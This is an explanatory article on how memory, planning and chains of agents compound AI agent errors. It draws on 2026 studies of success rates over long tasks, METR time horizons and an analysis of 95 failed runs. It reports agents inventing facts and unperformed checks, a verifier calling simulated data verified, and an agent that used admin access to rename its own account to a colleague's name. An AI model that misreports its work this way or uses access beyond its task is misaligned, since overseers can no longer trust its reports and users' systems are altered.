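# How memory, planning and chains of tool calls change the consequences of errors by AI agents

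## What an AI agent is and how one mistake can do more harm

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions, carries them out through other software, reads the results and decides what to do next. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, an agent can run commands on a computer, send emails or change database entries. The word "agent" is decades older than language models, and researchers have not agreed on one definition. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define it fairly narrowly as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, observes the results, updates its plan and repeats, while people check on it far less often than it acts.

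*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports that a global bank defines an agent as a system that formulates and executes a sequence of actions which change the state of other systems. These changes matter for errors because a wrong action goes straight into records, workflows and later decisions, whereas a wrong answer remains text until somebody acts on it.

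Language models make mistakes in both chatbots and agents. The concern about agents is that the components around the model turn small mistakes into large ones. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), for instance, write in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a task can cascade into high-impact actions. Judging that claim requires knowing what those components are.

### The agent loop

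Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The program first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through software, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of another tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The whole sequence, from start to finish, is called a run.

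The model only reads and writes text. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds its input, carries out the tool calls and stores the state of the run. The harness sets many of the limits on what the agent can do. Codex, for example, runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

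Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one in full. A wrong conclusion at step 3 is therefore still in the input at step 40, and the model keeps building on it unless a later result contradicts it.

The history cannot grow without end because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, including its own output, that it can take into account in one query. Performance declines before the window is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the text gets longer. Harnesses deal with the limit through compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a short summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant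 tool outputs. It then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. According to the article, overly aggressive compaction loses details whose importance becomes apparent only later.

### Memory, planning and orchestration

Compaction serves a single run, whereas persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the context window and reads again in later sessions. Its simplest form is a file of notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on the subject, explains why this changes the safety argument. If an agent resets after each task, its designer need only check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Once the agent keeps records, an old entry can influence the next action or even authorise it. A stored preference can silently determine the settings of a tool call, and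 a summary from months ago can override new evidence because the memory search ranks it higher.

Planning means breaking a goal into sub-goals. It becomes recursive when the agent breaks those into further sub-goals and revises the plan based on its own earlier results. Orchestration means coordinating many tool calls, or several agents, towards one goal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that does all of this. A lead agent analyses the question, draws up a plan and saves it to memory, because the harness cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It then starts several sub-agents, usually three to five, which search in parallel, each with its own context window. They return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to refine the plan and start more sub-agents.

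A sub-agent can work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the lead agent never sees most of that material. In the 2025 version, the lead agent also couldn't steer sub-agents while they worked, and the sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other. Early on, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

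Ali and colleagues put the single agent into standard notation. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a folder listing, and holds a memory state mₜ, which covers the context window and any stored notes. The model, with its parameters θ, selects an action aₜ:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

The memory then changes, and so does the state s of the world outside the agent:

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

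sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is how the agent chooses an action, μ is how it updates its memory, and ~ means that the world's response to the action can involve chance. A mistake in choosing aₜ can therefore persist in both the agent's memory and the world.

### One misread file name

Suppose a small company keeps two price lists in one folder, prices.csv and prices_old.csv. "Old" refers to customers on older contracts, and the billing software still reads that file every night. A model that sees only the names may well conclude that prices_old.csv is out of date. Guessing from names is normal, since Anthropic's engineers list folder structures, naming conventions and timestamps among the signals that help agents decide how to use a file. Syed and colleagues illustrate a misinterpreted instruction with a very similar case, in which an agent deletes active files matching "old".

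Suppose an employee types the two names into a chatbot and asks which file is safe to delete, and the chatbot picks the wrong one. Nothing in the company changes until somebody acts on that answer. The employee may follow the advice, remember the billing software, or ask a colleague.

Now the employee asks an agent to clear unused files out of the folder. The agent lists the files, selects prices_old.csv and deletes it. The deletion works, so the tool returns no error that would prompt the model to check its choice. Overnight the billing software uses prices.csv instead and emails two hundred customers the wrong invoice. The next morning the employee can restore the file from a backup but cannot unsend the invoices.

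Suppose the same agent has a persistent memory, and at the end of its run it writes a note that prices_old.csv is obsolete. The employee restores the file and thinks the problem is fixed, but doesn't know about the note, which stays in the agent's memory. A week later, a colleague asks the agent for a quote for a customer on an older contract. The agent reads its note, skips the restored file and quotes the wrong price.

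Finally, in a group of agents, a lead agent passes the conclusion on to sub-agents. One reissues invoices, another answers customers' emails, and a third updates the staff handbook. All three have the sentence about the obsolete file in their instructions, and none has seen the folder. Their reports agree, so the lead agent appears to have three confirmations, but all of them rest on the same guess.

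### Four ways a consequence can grow

The expected harm from an error can grow with its likelihood, reach, duration or irreversibility. Likelihood is the chance that the error occurs and leads to an action. Reach is the number of people, systems and other agents it affects. Duration is how long it keeps influencing decisions, and irreversibility is the damage that remains after the best available repair. Below, amplification means an increase in an error's expected harm through any of these four factors.

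Syed and colleagues rate failures on a similar list of criteria: scope, reversibility, how autonomously the agent was acting when it failed, and how easily people can detect the failure before it causes harm. They stress that their ratings are illustrative judgements that nobody has validated empirically. Autonomy and detectability seem to be causes of harm rather than dimensions of it, since an error that nobody notices has more time to spread.

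*Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "Autonomy and detectability look more like causes of harm than dimensions of it, since an error that nobody notices has more time to spread."*

The notation of Ali and colleagues helps to separate an error's duration from its irreversibility. An error lasts as long as either the memory m or the world s holds wrong content that later decisions draw on. Irreversibility concerns s. The harness can restore an earlier copy of m, but a sent invoice is an external effect, a change in a system outside the agent that restoring the agent's own state does not undo.

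Memory plausibly has the most effect on an error's duration, and on its reach when several users or agents read the same store. It can also make an error more likely if the model relies on an outdated note over current information. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary, can make errors more likely too. If the employee had mentioned early in the run that billing needs the old price list, a careless summary could have dropped the warning.

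Planning mainly makes errors more likely, because a long plan has more steps that can go wrong and because a false assumption near the top affects every sub-goal below it. Orchestration lets errors reach further and adds handovers between agents. Ali and colleagues cite research that traces most failures of multi-agent systems to specification and coordination rather than to the reasoning of individual agents.

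Whether an agent's action is irreversible depends on the tools and permissions that the harness grants. An agent with no memory and a one-step plan can still delete the wrong database. Memory, planning and orchestration matter only indirectly, by allowing more external effects to accumulate before a person steps in.

### Why amplification has to be shown

The same features also let an agent catch its mistakes. In the loop that Bolin describes, each result returns to the model, which can take it into account "and try again". A chatbot gets no such feedback from the world. The agent in the example could have opened prices_old.csv, searched for programs that read it, or moved it to another folder for a week. A plan can include such steps. An agent's memory can store a note that billing depends on the file, which can help prevent the same mistake later. A sub-agent with a fresh context window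 may also question a conclusion that the lead agent takes for granted.

Anthropic combines regular checkpoints with systems that resume a run from the point of failure, and found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well". Its system of a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, which measured the quality of research answers, not the harm from wrong ones. Multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as chats. Anthropic's engineers write that errors compound in agents, and that without mitigations minor system failures can be catastrophic.

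Agents' ability to correct their own errors without help is doubtful. Ali and colleagues cite studies in which a model's reflection on its own work was unreliable without external feedback. The ability to undo errors is even less developed. Ding and colleagues found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

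If an agent with memory does damage, that alone does not show that memory made the damage worse. The clean way to find out is to run a matched control, a copy of a test that differs only in the suspected cause. For example, researchers could use the same folder, task and misleading name, once with memory switched on and once with it off. It also matters whether the harm was realised, meaning that a real party suffered it, or whether researchers showed only that it could happen.

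### Agents in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated the best-known measurements of what agents can do in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR rates tasks by how long they take people. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites press reports on the update, according to which recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind, since METR staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

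Figures from inside companies are more modest than benchmark results. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked complete could still contain mistakes that needed substantial correction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents do in practice. The two kinds of figure measure different things, since benchmarks favour tasks whose results a computer can check. The gap still matters, because mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed where no automatic check exists.

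Many companies use AI agents, but surveys differ on how much authority companies give them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. PYMNTS reported in November that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, and 21% said agents initiate financial transactions. Differences in samples and wording probably explain much of the gap between the PYMNTS and EY results.

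Groups of agents are less common. In a Deloitte survey of 501 leaders, reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Ali and colleagues likewise found that most corporate deployments were workflows in which designers set the order of steps in advance and the model carries out some of them.

The best field evidence on irreversibility comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude itself classified the calls, and the data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could also examine the calls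 only one at a time and could not reconstruct the runs they belonged to.

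## Failure rates as tasks get longer

Data on single tool calls, such as Anthropic's, do not show how the risk of failure builds up over a whole run. An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the result. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer. They counted wrong or unfinished work in test environments, so their results show how likely errors are but not how much harm they do.

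Researchers use "length" in two senses. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it. METR instead measures length by the time a skilled person needs. Some apparent contradictions between studies come from mixing the two senses.

### A constant chance of error at every step

Suppose a task needs T steps, and at each step the agent has the same chance e of making a fatal error, meaning one that nothing later repairs. Suppose also that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at any other. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − e, through the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and through all T with probability

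P(success) = (1 − e)ᵀ

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. The success rate falls to one half at 69 steps, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69. Halving e roughly doubles that number of steps.

If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a fatal error drops to 0.1% per step, and success at 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise it to 99%, but if the second check misses the same errors as the first, success stays at 90%. In the earlier example of the two price lists, no number of checks for error messages would have caught the deletion.

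Real agents break the assumptions behind the formula. They sometimes repair mistakes later, some steps are harder than others, and one mistake can cause the next. The formula is still a useful baseline, because a success rate that falls faster or slower than it predicts shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### What happened when researchers made tasks longer

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) claims that agents' performance declines faster than the baseline as tasks get longer. The researchers built 396 tasks in code editing, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long each would take a person. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted each task three times in a plain agent loop and three times with a notepad added, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

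Khanal and colleagues' evidence for the faster decline is thin. They treat a medium task as twice as long as a short one, and a long task as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula gives 0.758⁴, or 33%, for long ones, but it completed only 22%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, which gives 29% for medium ones, but it completed only 12%. However, Mistral Nemo also completed 12% of long tasks, where the formula gives only 8%, so over that length it declined more slowly than the baseline.

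The averages over all ten models do not support the claim either. The average success rate on short tasks was 76.3%, which predicts a rate of 0.763⁴, or 34%, on long tasks, but the models completed 50.5% of them. Part of this gap comes from averaging over unequal models, since strong models still succeed at lengths where weak ones almost always fail. Raising each model's short-task rate to the fourth power before averaging removes that problem, and the result is still below the observed rate.

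| Time a person needs | Observed success (plain loop) | Formula applied to the average | Formula applied to each model, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes (short) | 76.3% | starting point | starting point |
| 5 to 30 minutes (medium) | 59.8% | 58% | 62% |
| 30 to 120 minutes (long) | 50.5% | 34% | 46% |
| Over 120 minutes (very long) | 52.1% | below 34% | below 46% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than their own baseline. On medium tasks, the averages were close to the baseline, but several weaker models fell well short of it.

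A more basic problem is that T in the formula counts steps, while these groups sort tasks by how long they take a person. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a code task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. When they gave partial credit for completed sub-tasks, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long tasks in code editing, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which would lower success even if the number of steps stayed the same.

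The notepad was a simple form of memory that let the agent write notes, which the harness inserted into every later prompt. It did not improve any model's average score on tasks of more than half an hour, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. This is evidence against the assumption that notes make long runs more reliable. However, the harness limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input, so a growing notepad left less room for work. The notes also did not carry over to later runs, so the result does not cover persistent memory.

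Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured task length in steps, testing nine models on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, for 10,664 runs in total. The agent had to keep track of account balances, follow a variable through a series of reassignments, apply a sequence of edits to a short text, or follow a hidden chain of nodes, making a tool call at each node to find the next one. A computer checked every answer exactly. The formula described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

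The formula fits less well on the chain task, which most resembles real agent work. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at two and four steps, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at sixteen. A constant error rate that gives 27% at sixteen steps would give 72% at four. The strongest models' success rates stayed high for longer than the formula implies and then fell faster. The published success rates for this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs per combination, so the curves are rough. Most of the models were old by late 2026.

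Mittal found that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Part of this fall probably comes from old mistakes carried forward rather than a higher rate of new ones. For example, an agent that gets one account balance wrong will keep reporting wrong balances afterwards.

Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text causes the decline. Normally, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third. When the harness kept only a shortened history, each doubling halved the odds. When all the operations came in a single prompt, the odds fell at about the same rate as in the normal version, but from a lower start. Mittal concludes that steps cause the decline and that cutting the context makes it worse. The shortened history also removed the agent's own earlier work, so the experiment can't fully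 separate the effect of less text from the effect of less information.

Mittal's projections for other benchmarks deserve less trust. Mittal uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 for them, which gives a success rate of 0.61⁸, or 2%, on an eight-step task, but projects 42%.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's length as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Buying wireless headphones online for under $200 has a length of eight. An agent's wasted steps therefore don't make a task count as longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent cannot skip, and web and simulated robot tasks by joining several independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, using GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four areas.

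Success rates stayed fairly stable while tasks had few sub-tasks, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks, while even a small extension made robot tasks much harder. A constant error rate cannot produce a plateau followed by a drop, because (1 − e)ᵀ falls fastest at the start and then flattens out. The chance of error must have risen as tasks grew, perhaps because the agent had more goals and constraints to track at once.

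A language model attributed many of the failures to poor sub-plans and forgotten constraints. Its labels agreed well with one human annotator's on 40 failed runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two human experts labelling a set of 40 agreed with each other less (κ = 0.61), so the causes are somewhat hard to tell apart.

### Runs that go well and runs that derail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they may occur together, for example when an agent misreads the task at the start and then gets many later steps wrong. In 100-step tasks with an average error rate of 1% per step, each run contains one error on average. If the errors are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one and fail. If instead one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, the average is the same but 99% of runs succeed.

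Correlation therefore raises the success rate if the average error rate stays the same. In their appendix, Khanal and colleagues instead derive a success rate below the baseline for correlated errors, because they assume that one wrong assumption leads to further wrong steps. Those steps can lower the success rate if the agent could have recovered from the first mistake alone, but they are additional errors, which raise the average error rate.

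A milder mixture is more realistic. Suppose nine runs in ten have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the tenth has 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but 81% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% error rate. At 200 steps, 74% succeed, compared with 13%. The success rate drops quickly at first as the high-error runs fail, then flattens because most of the remaining runs have the low error rate. Variation like this between runs could explain why the models in *Beyond pass@1* did about equally well on long and very long tasks, though a different mix of tasks could also explain it.

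Other findings also point to runs that derail as a whole. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error. Wang and colleagues describe a breaking region in which failures change from local errors that an agent can repair into derailed runs that it cannot. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing even the first sub-task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. (When in a run the decisive mistake happens is a separate question, which a study of 95 failed runs addresses.)

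Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect derailment automatically, by measuring how varied an agent's tool use is over five consecutive calls. DeepSeek V3 triggered the detector in 19% of its very long runs, and the six weakest models never did. The researchers infer that stronger models derail more often because they try more ambitious strategies. But an agent can trigger the detector by using four different tools in five calls, which is often a sensible way to work, while an agent stuck repeating one tool call scores zero. The researchers had also not yet checked the detector against runs labelled by hand, so the 19% is weak evidence of derailment.

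Success also clusters by task. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all of eight attempts 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, of the time. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Running an agent again helps when it failed by chance, but does little for tasks it consistently gets wrong.

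### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how task length affects success. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long an agent can work without supervision. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

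For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. An agent's 50% or 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses that success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

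On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, not that it has a 50% chance on each one.

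METR has several reservations about its own figures. Its tasks are well specified and automatically scorable, while much paid work is neither. Agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The people METR timed knew little about the projects in advance, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

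Kinniment and colleagues responded to that limit in their November 2026 update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the new tasks that depend on judgement.

The figures also depend on how they are estimated. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

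The difficulty of a task for a model also does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily on longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is another reason to doubt that each extra minute adds the same chance of failure.

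### Why a 50% horizon overstates reliability

The 50% horizon, T₅₀, measures capability as the length of task an agent can complete about half the time. A company that lets an agent change customer records needs a far higher success rate. Under the simple formula, the task length for 80% success is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 × T₅₀, or roughly a third of T₅₀. For 99% success it is one sixty-ninth. If the formula held for human time, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would shrink to about two minutes at 99%.

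That figure is only an illustration, since the formula fits human time poorly. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures a 99% threshold allows.

METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons. But if the 50% horizon stays 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, and both double every four months, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach today's 50% horizon.

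OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks partly test the formula, which implies that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In October, the estimated success rate was 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, so the formula gives 21% for tasks twice as long. The estimate for those was 35%, so success fell more slowly than the formula implies as tasks got longer. The March estimates show the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

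Naam makes the same comparison at a stricter threshold. He writes that the length of internal task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and cover only a few months, a short period for judging a trend. But unlike METR's tasks, OpenAI's come from work that people at the company needed done.

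## Wrong plans that are carried to the end: 95 failed runs

In many failed runs, the agent makes a mistake early, bases its plan on it and follows the plan to the end, even though results along the way contradict it. Success rates measure only how often long runs fail, so they don't show this pattern.

### How a wrong sub-goal becomes a fact

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, treat the agent's plan as a separate part of the loop. At step t the model writes a plan zₜ from its memory mₜ and its latest observation oₜ, and then chooses an action that follows from the plan. The memory itself combines four things:

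mₜ = μ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, zₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ₋₁ is the previous plan and fₜ₋₁ is the feedback from the previous action. The old plan influences the new one because it is still in the agent's memory and because it determined the action that produced the feedback.

Suppose the agent from the example of the two price lists has to raise all prices by 3%. It plans to find the current price list, update it and tell customers. It decides from the file names that prices.csv is the only current list, updates it, and confirms that every price in it has gone up by 3%. In the next round of planning, its history contains the line "all prices updated", and it treats this assumption as a result. So it emails every customer about the increase, including those on older contracts, whose prices in prices_old.csv haven't changed. The check was accurate, but the agent chose which file to check from the same plan that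 contained the mistake. If a customer complains, the agent may send a correction without opening prices_old.csv.

There is some experimental evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers gave models the correct plan and all the knowledge they needed, then inserted wrong outputs into the history. Accuracy on later steps fell. Since the researchers inserted the errors themselves, harder tasks cannot explain the drop. The paper also cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain that difference.

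### What the 95-run study recorded

Wang and colleagues used failed runs from two public collections to study where errors enter a run, how they spread and what could have stopped them. The first collection, Who&When, holds 184 failed attempts at questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. The second collection, MAD, supplied 19 logs from several systems. The researchers dropped seven very long logs and analyzed 96 of the rest within their budget. One of these runs had a correct answer, which left 88 failed runs from Who&When and seven from MAD.

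The protocol has 38 entries for each run. The central one is the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. Other entries record the steps that reused the error, the step at which the wrong output became final, any evidence against the error, any response to it, and the safeguards that could have caught it. Every entry that names a step must cite a place in the log, so a reader can check it.

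A separate instance of the language model Claude annotated each run after reading the whole log. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with people using the same protocol. Their main check compares Claude's annotations with labels that people had already given the Who&When runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude did not use these labels. The step it marked as the origin of the error matched the human label exactly in 40 of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. It was later in the other 11, which the researchers checked by hand.

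This agreement is weaker than it looks. Half of the CaptainAgent runs have about nine steps or fewer, and in a nine-step run a random guess would land within one step of the label about three times in ten. In the longer Magentic-One runs, agreement within one step was 45%. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and Parmar, 2026), even the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs with human-verified annotations. The human labels also don't cover ignored evidence, so the figures on that point rest on Claude's judgement alone.

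### Errors that start early

In the Who&When runs, the fault that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the final wrong output came a median of 67% of the run later. The protocol favours early origins because it selects the earliest fault that led to the failure, but studies that relied more on people found a similar pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand for *Failure as a Process*. They found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 runs and found that agents often failed to recover from the first one and rarely caught it themselves.

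In 40 of the 95 runs, the failure began when an agent that had adequate information made a wrong decision. In 25, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. Some agents passed placeholder text, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the error came before any work on the question, when the manager gave its team a garbled or entirely different task. The team's experts could then do every step well and still answer the wrong question.

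Some failures had less to do with plans. The researchers noticed a recurring ending in the Magentic-One runs and searched the text of all 184 Who&When logs for it. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. This result does not depend on Claude's annotation.

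### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these two groups make up 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In seven runs, agents acted on the evidence, but the runs still failed.

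This does not mean that agents ignore 88% of the evidence against their mistakes, because the collections contain only failed runs and leave out every run in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Both collections also date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Only four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that can detect loops, but the new plan typically chose a different next step without revising the mistaken belief behind the loop, and the agents looped again in another way.

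Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much repair matters. It extends the constant-error formula from the previous section by adding a state in which a run contains an error but has not yet failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance r of repairing itself. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean if r is zero, compared with about 60% if r is 25%. The researchers chose the input probabilities for illustration.

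Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The other four had errors in state that several agents shared. In practice, fewer than 35 runs might be recovered, because a harness can only go back to the right point if something has identified the error.

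According to the annotation, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed the error in 70 runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 64, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 41. These are judgements based on logs, because nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

The 95 runs also provide little evidence about irreversible harm, because the agents only answered questions and wrote programs in sandboxes. The annotation recorded no external effects that outlasted a run.

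### Waiting 81 turns for a reply

Wang and colleagues take their running example from a different benchmark, in which agents work for a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and waited.

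For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account name still wrong.

Two observations in the log showed what had gone wrong, but the agent didn't act on them. Its new plan was to wait, which produced no error message. The lack of a reply could equally have meant that the colleague was slow or that the message had gone to the wrong person. A limit on waiting would have ended the run sooner, but the renamed account would have needed a separate repair.

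### Agents that repeat themselves

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured a stricter kind of repetition. It counts a loop when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, so the step adds no information. In one run, an agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. The loop ended when the agent marked it.

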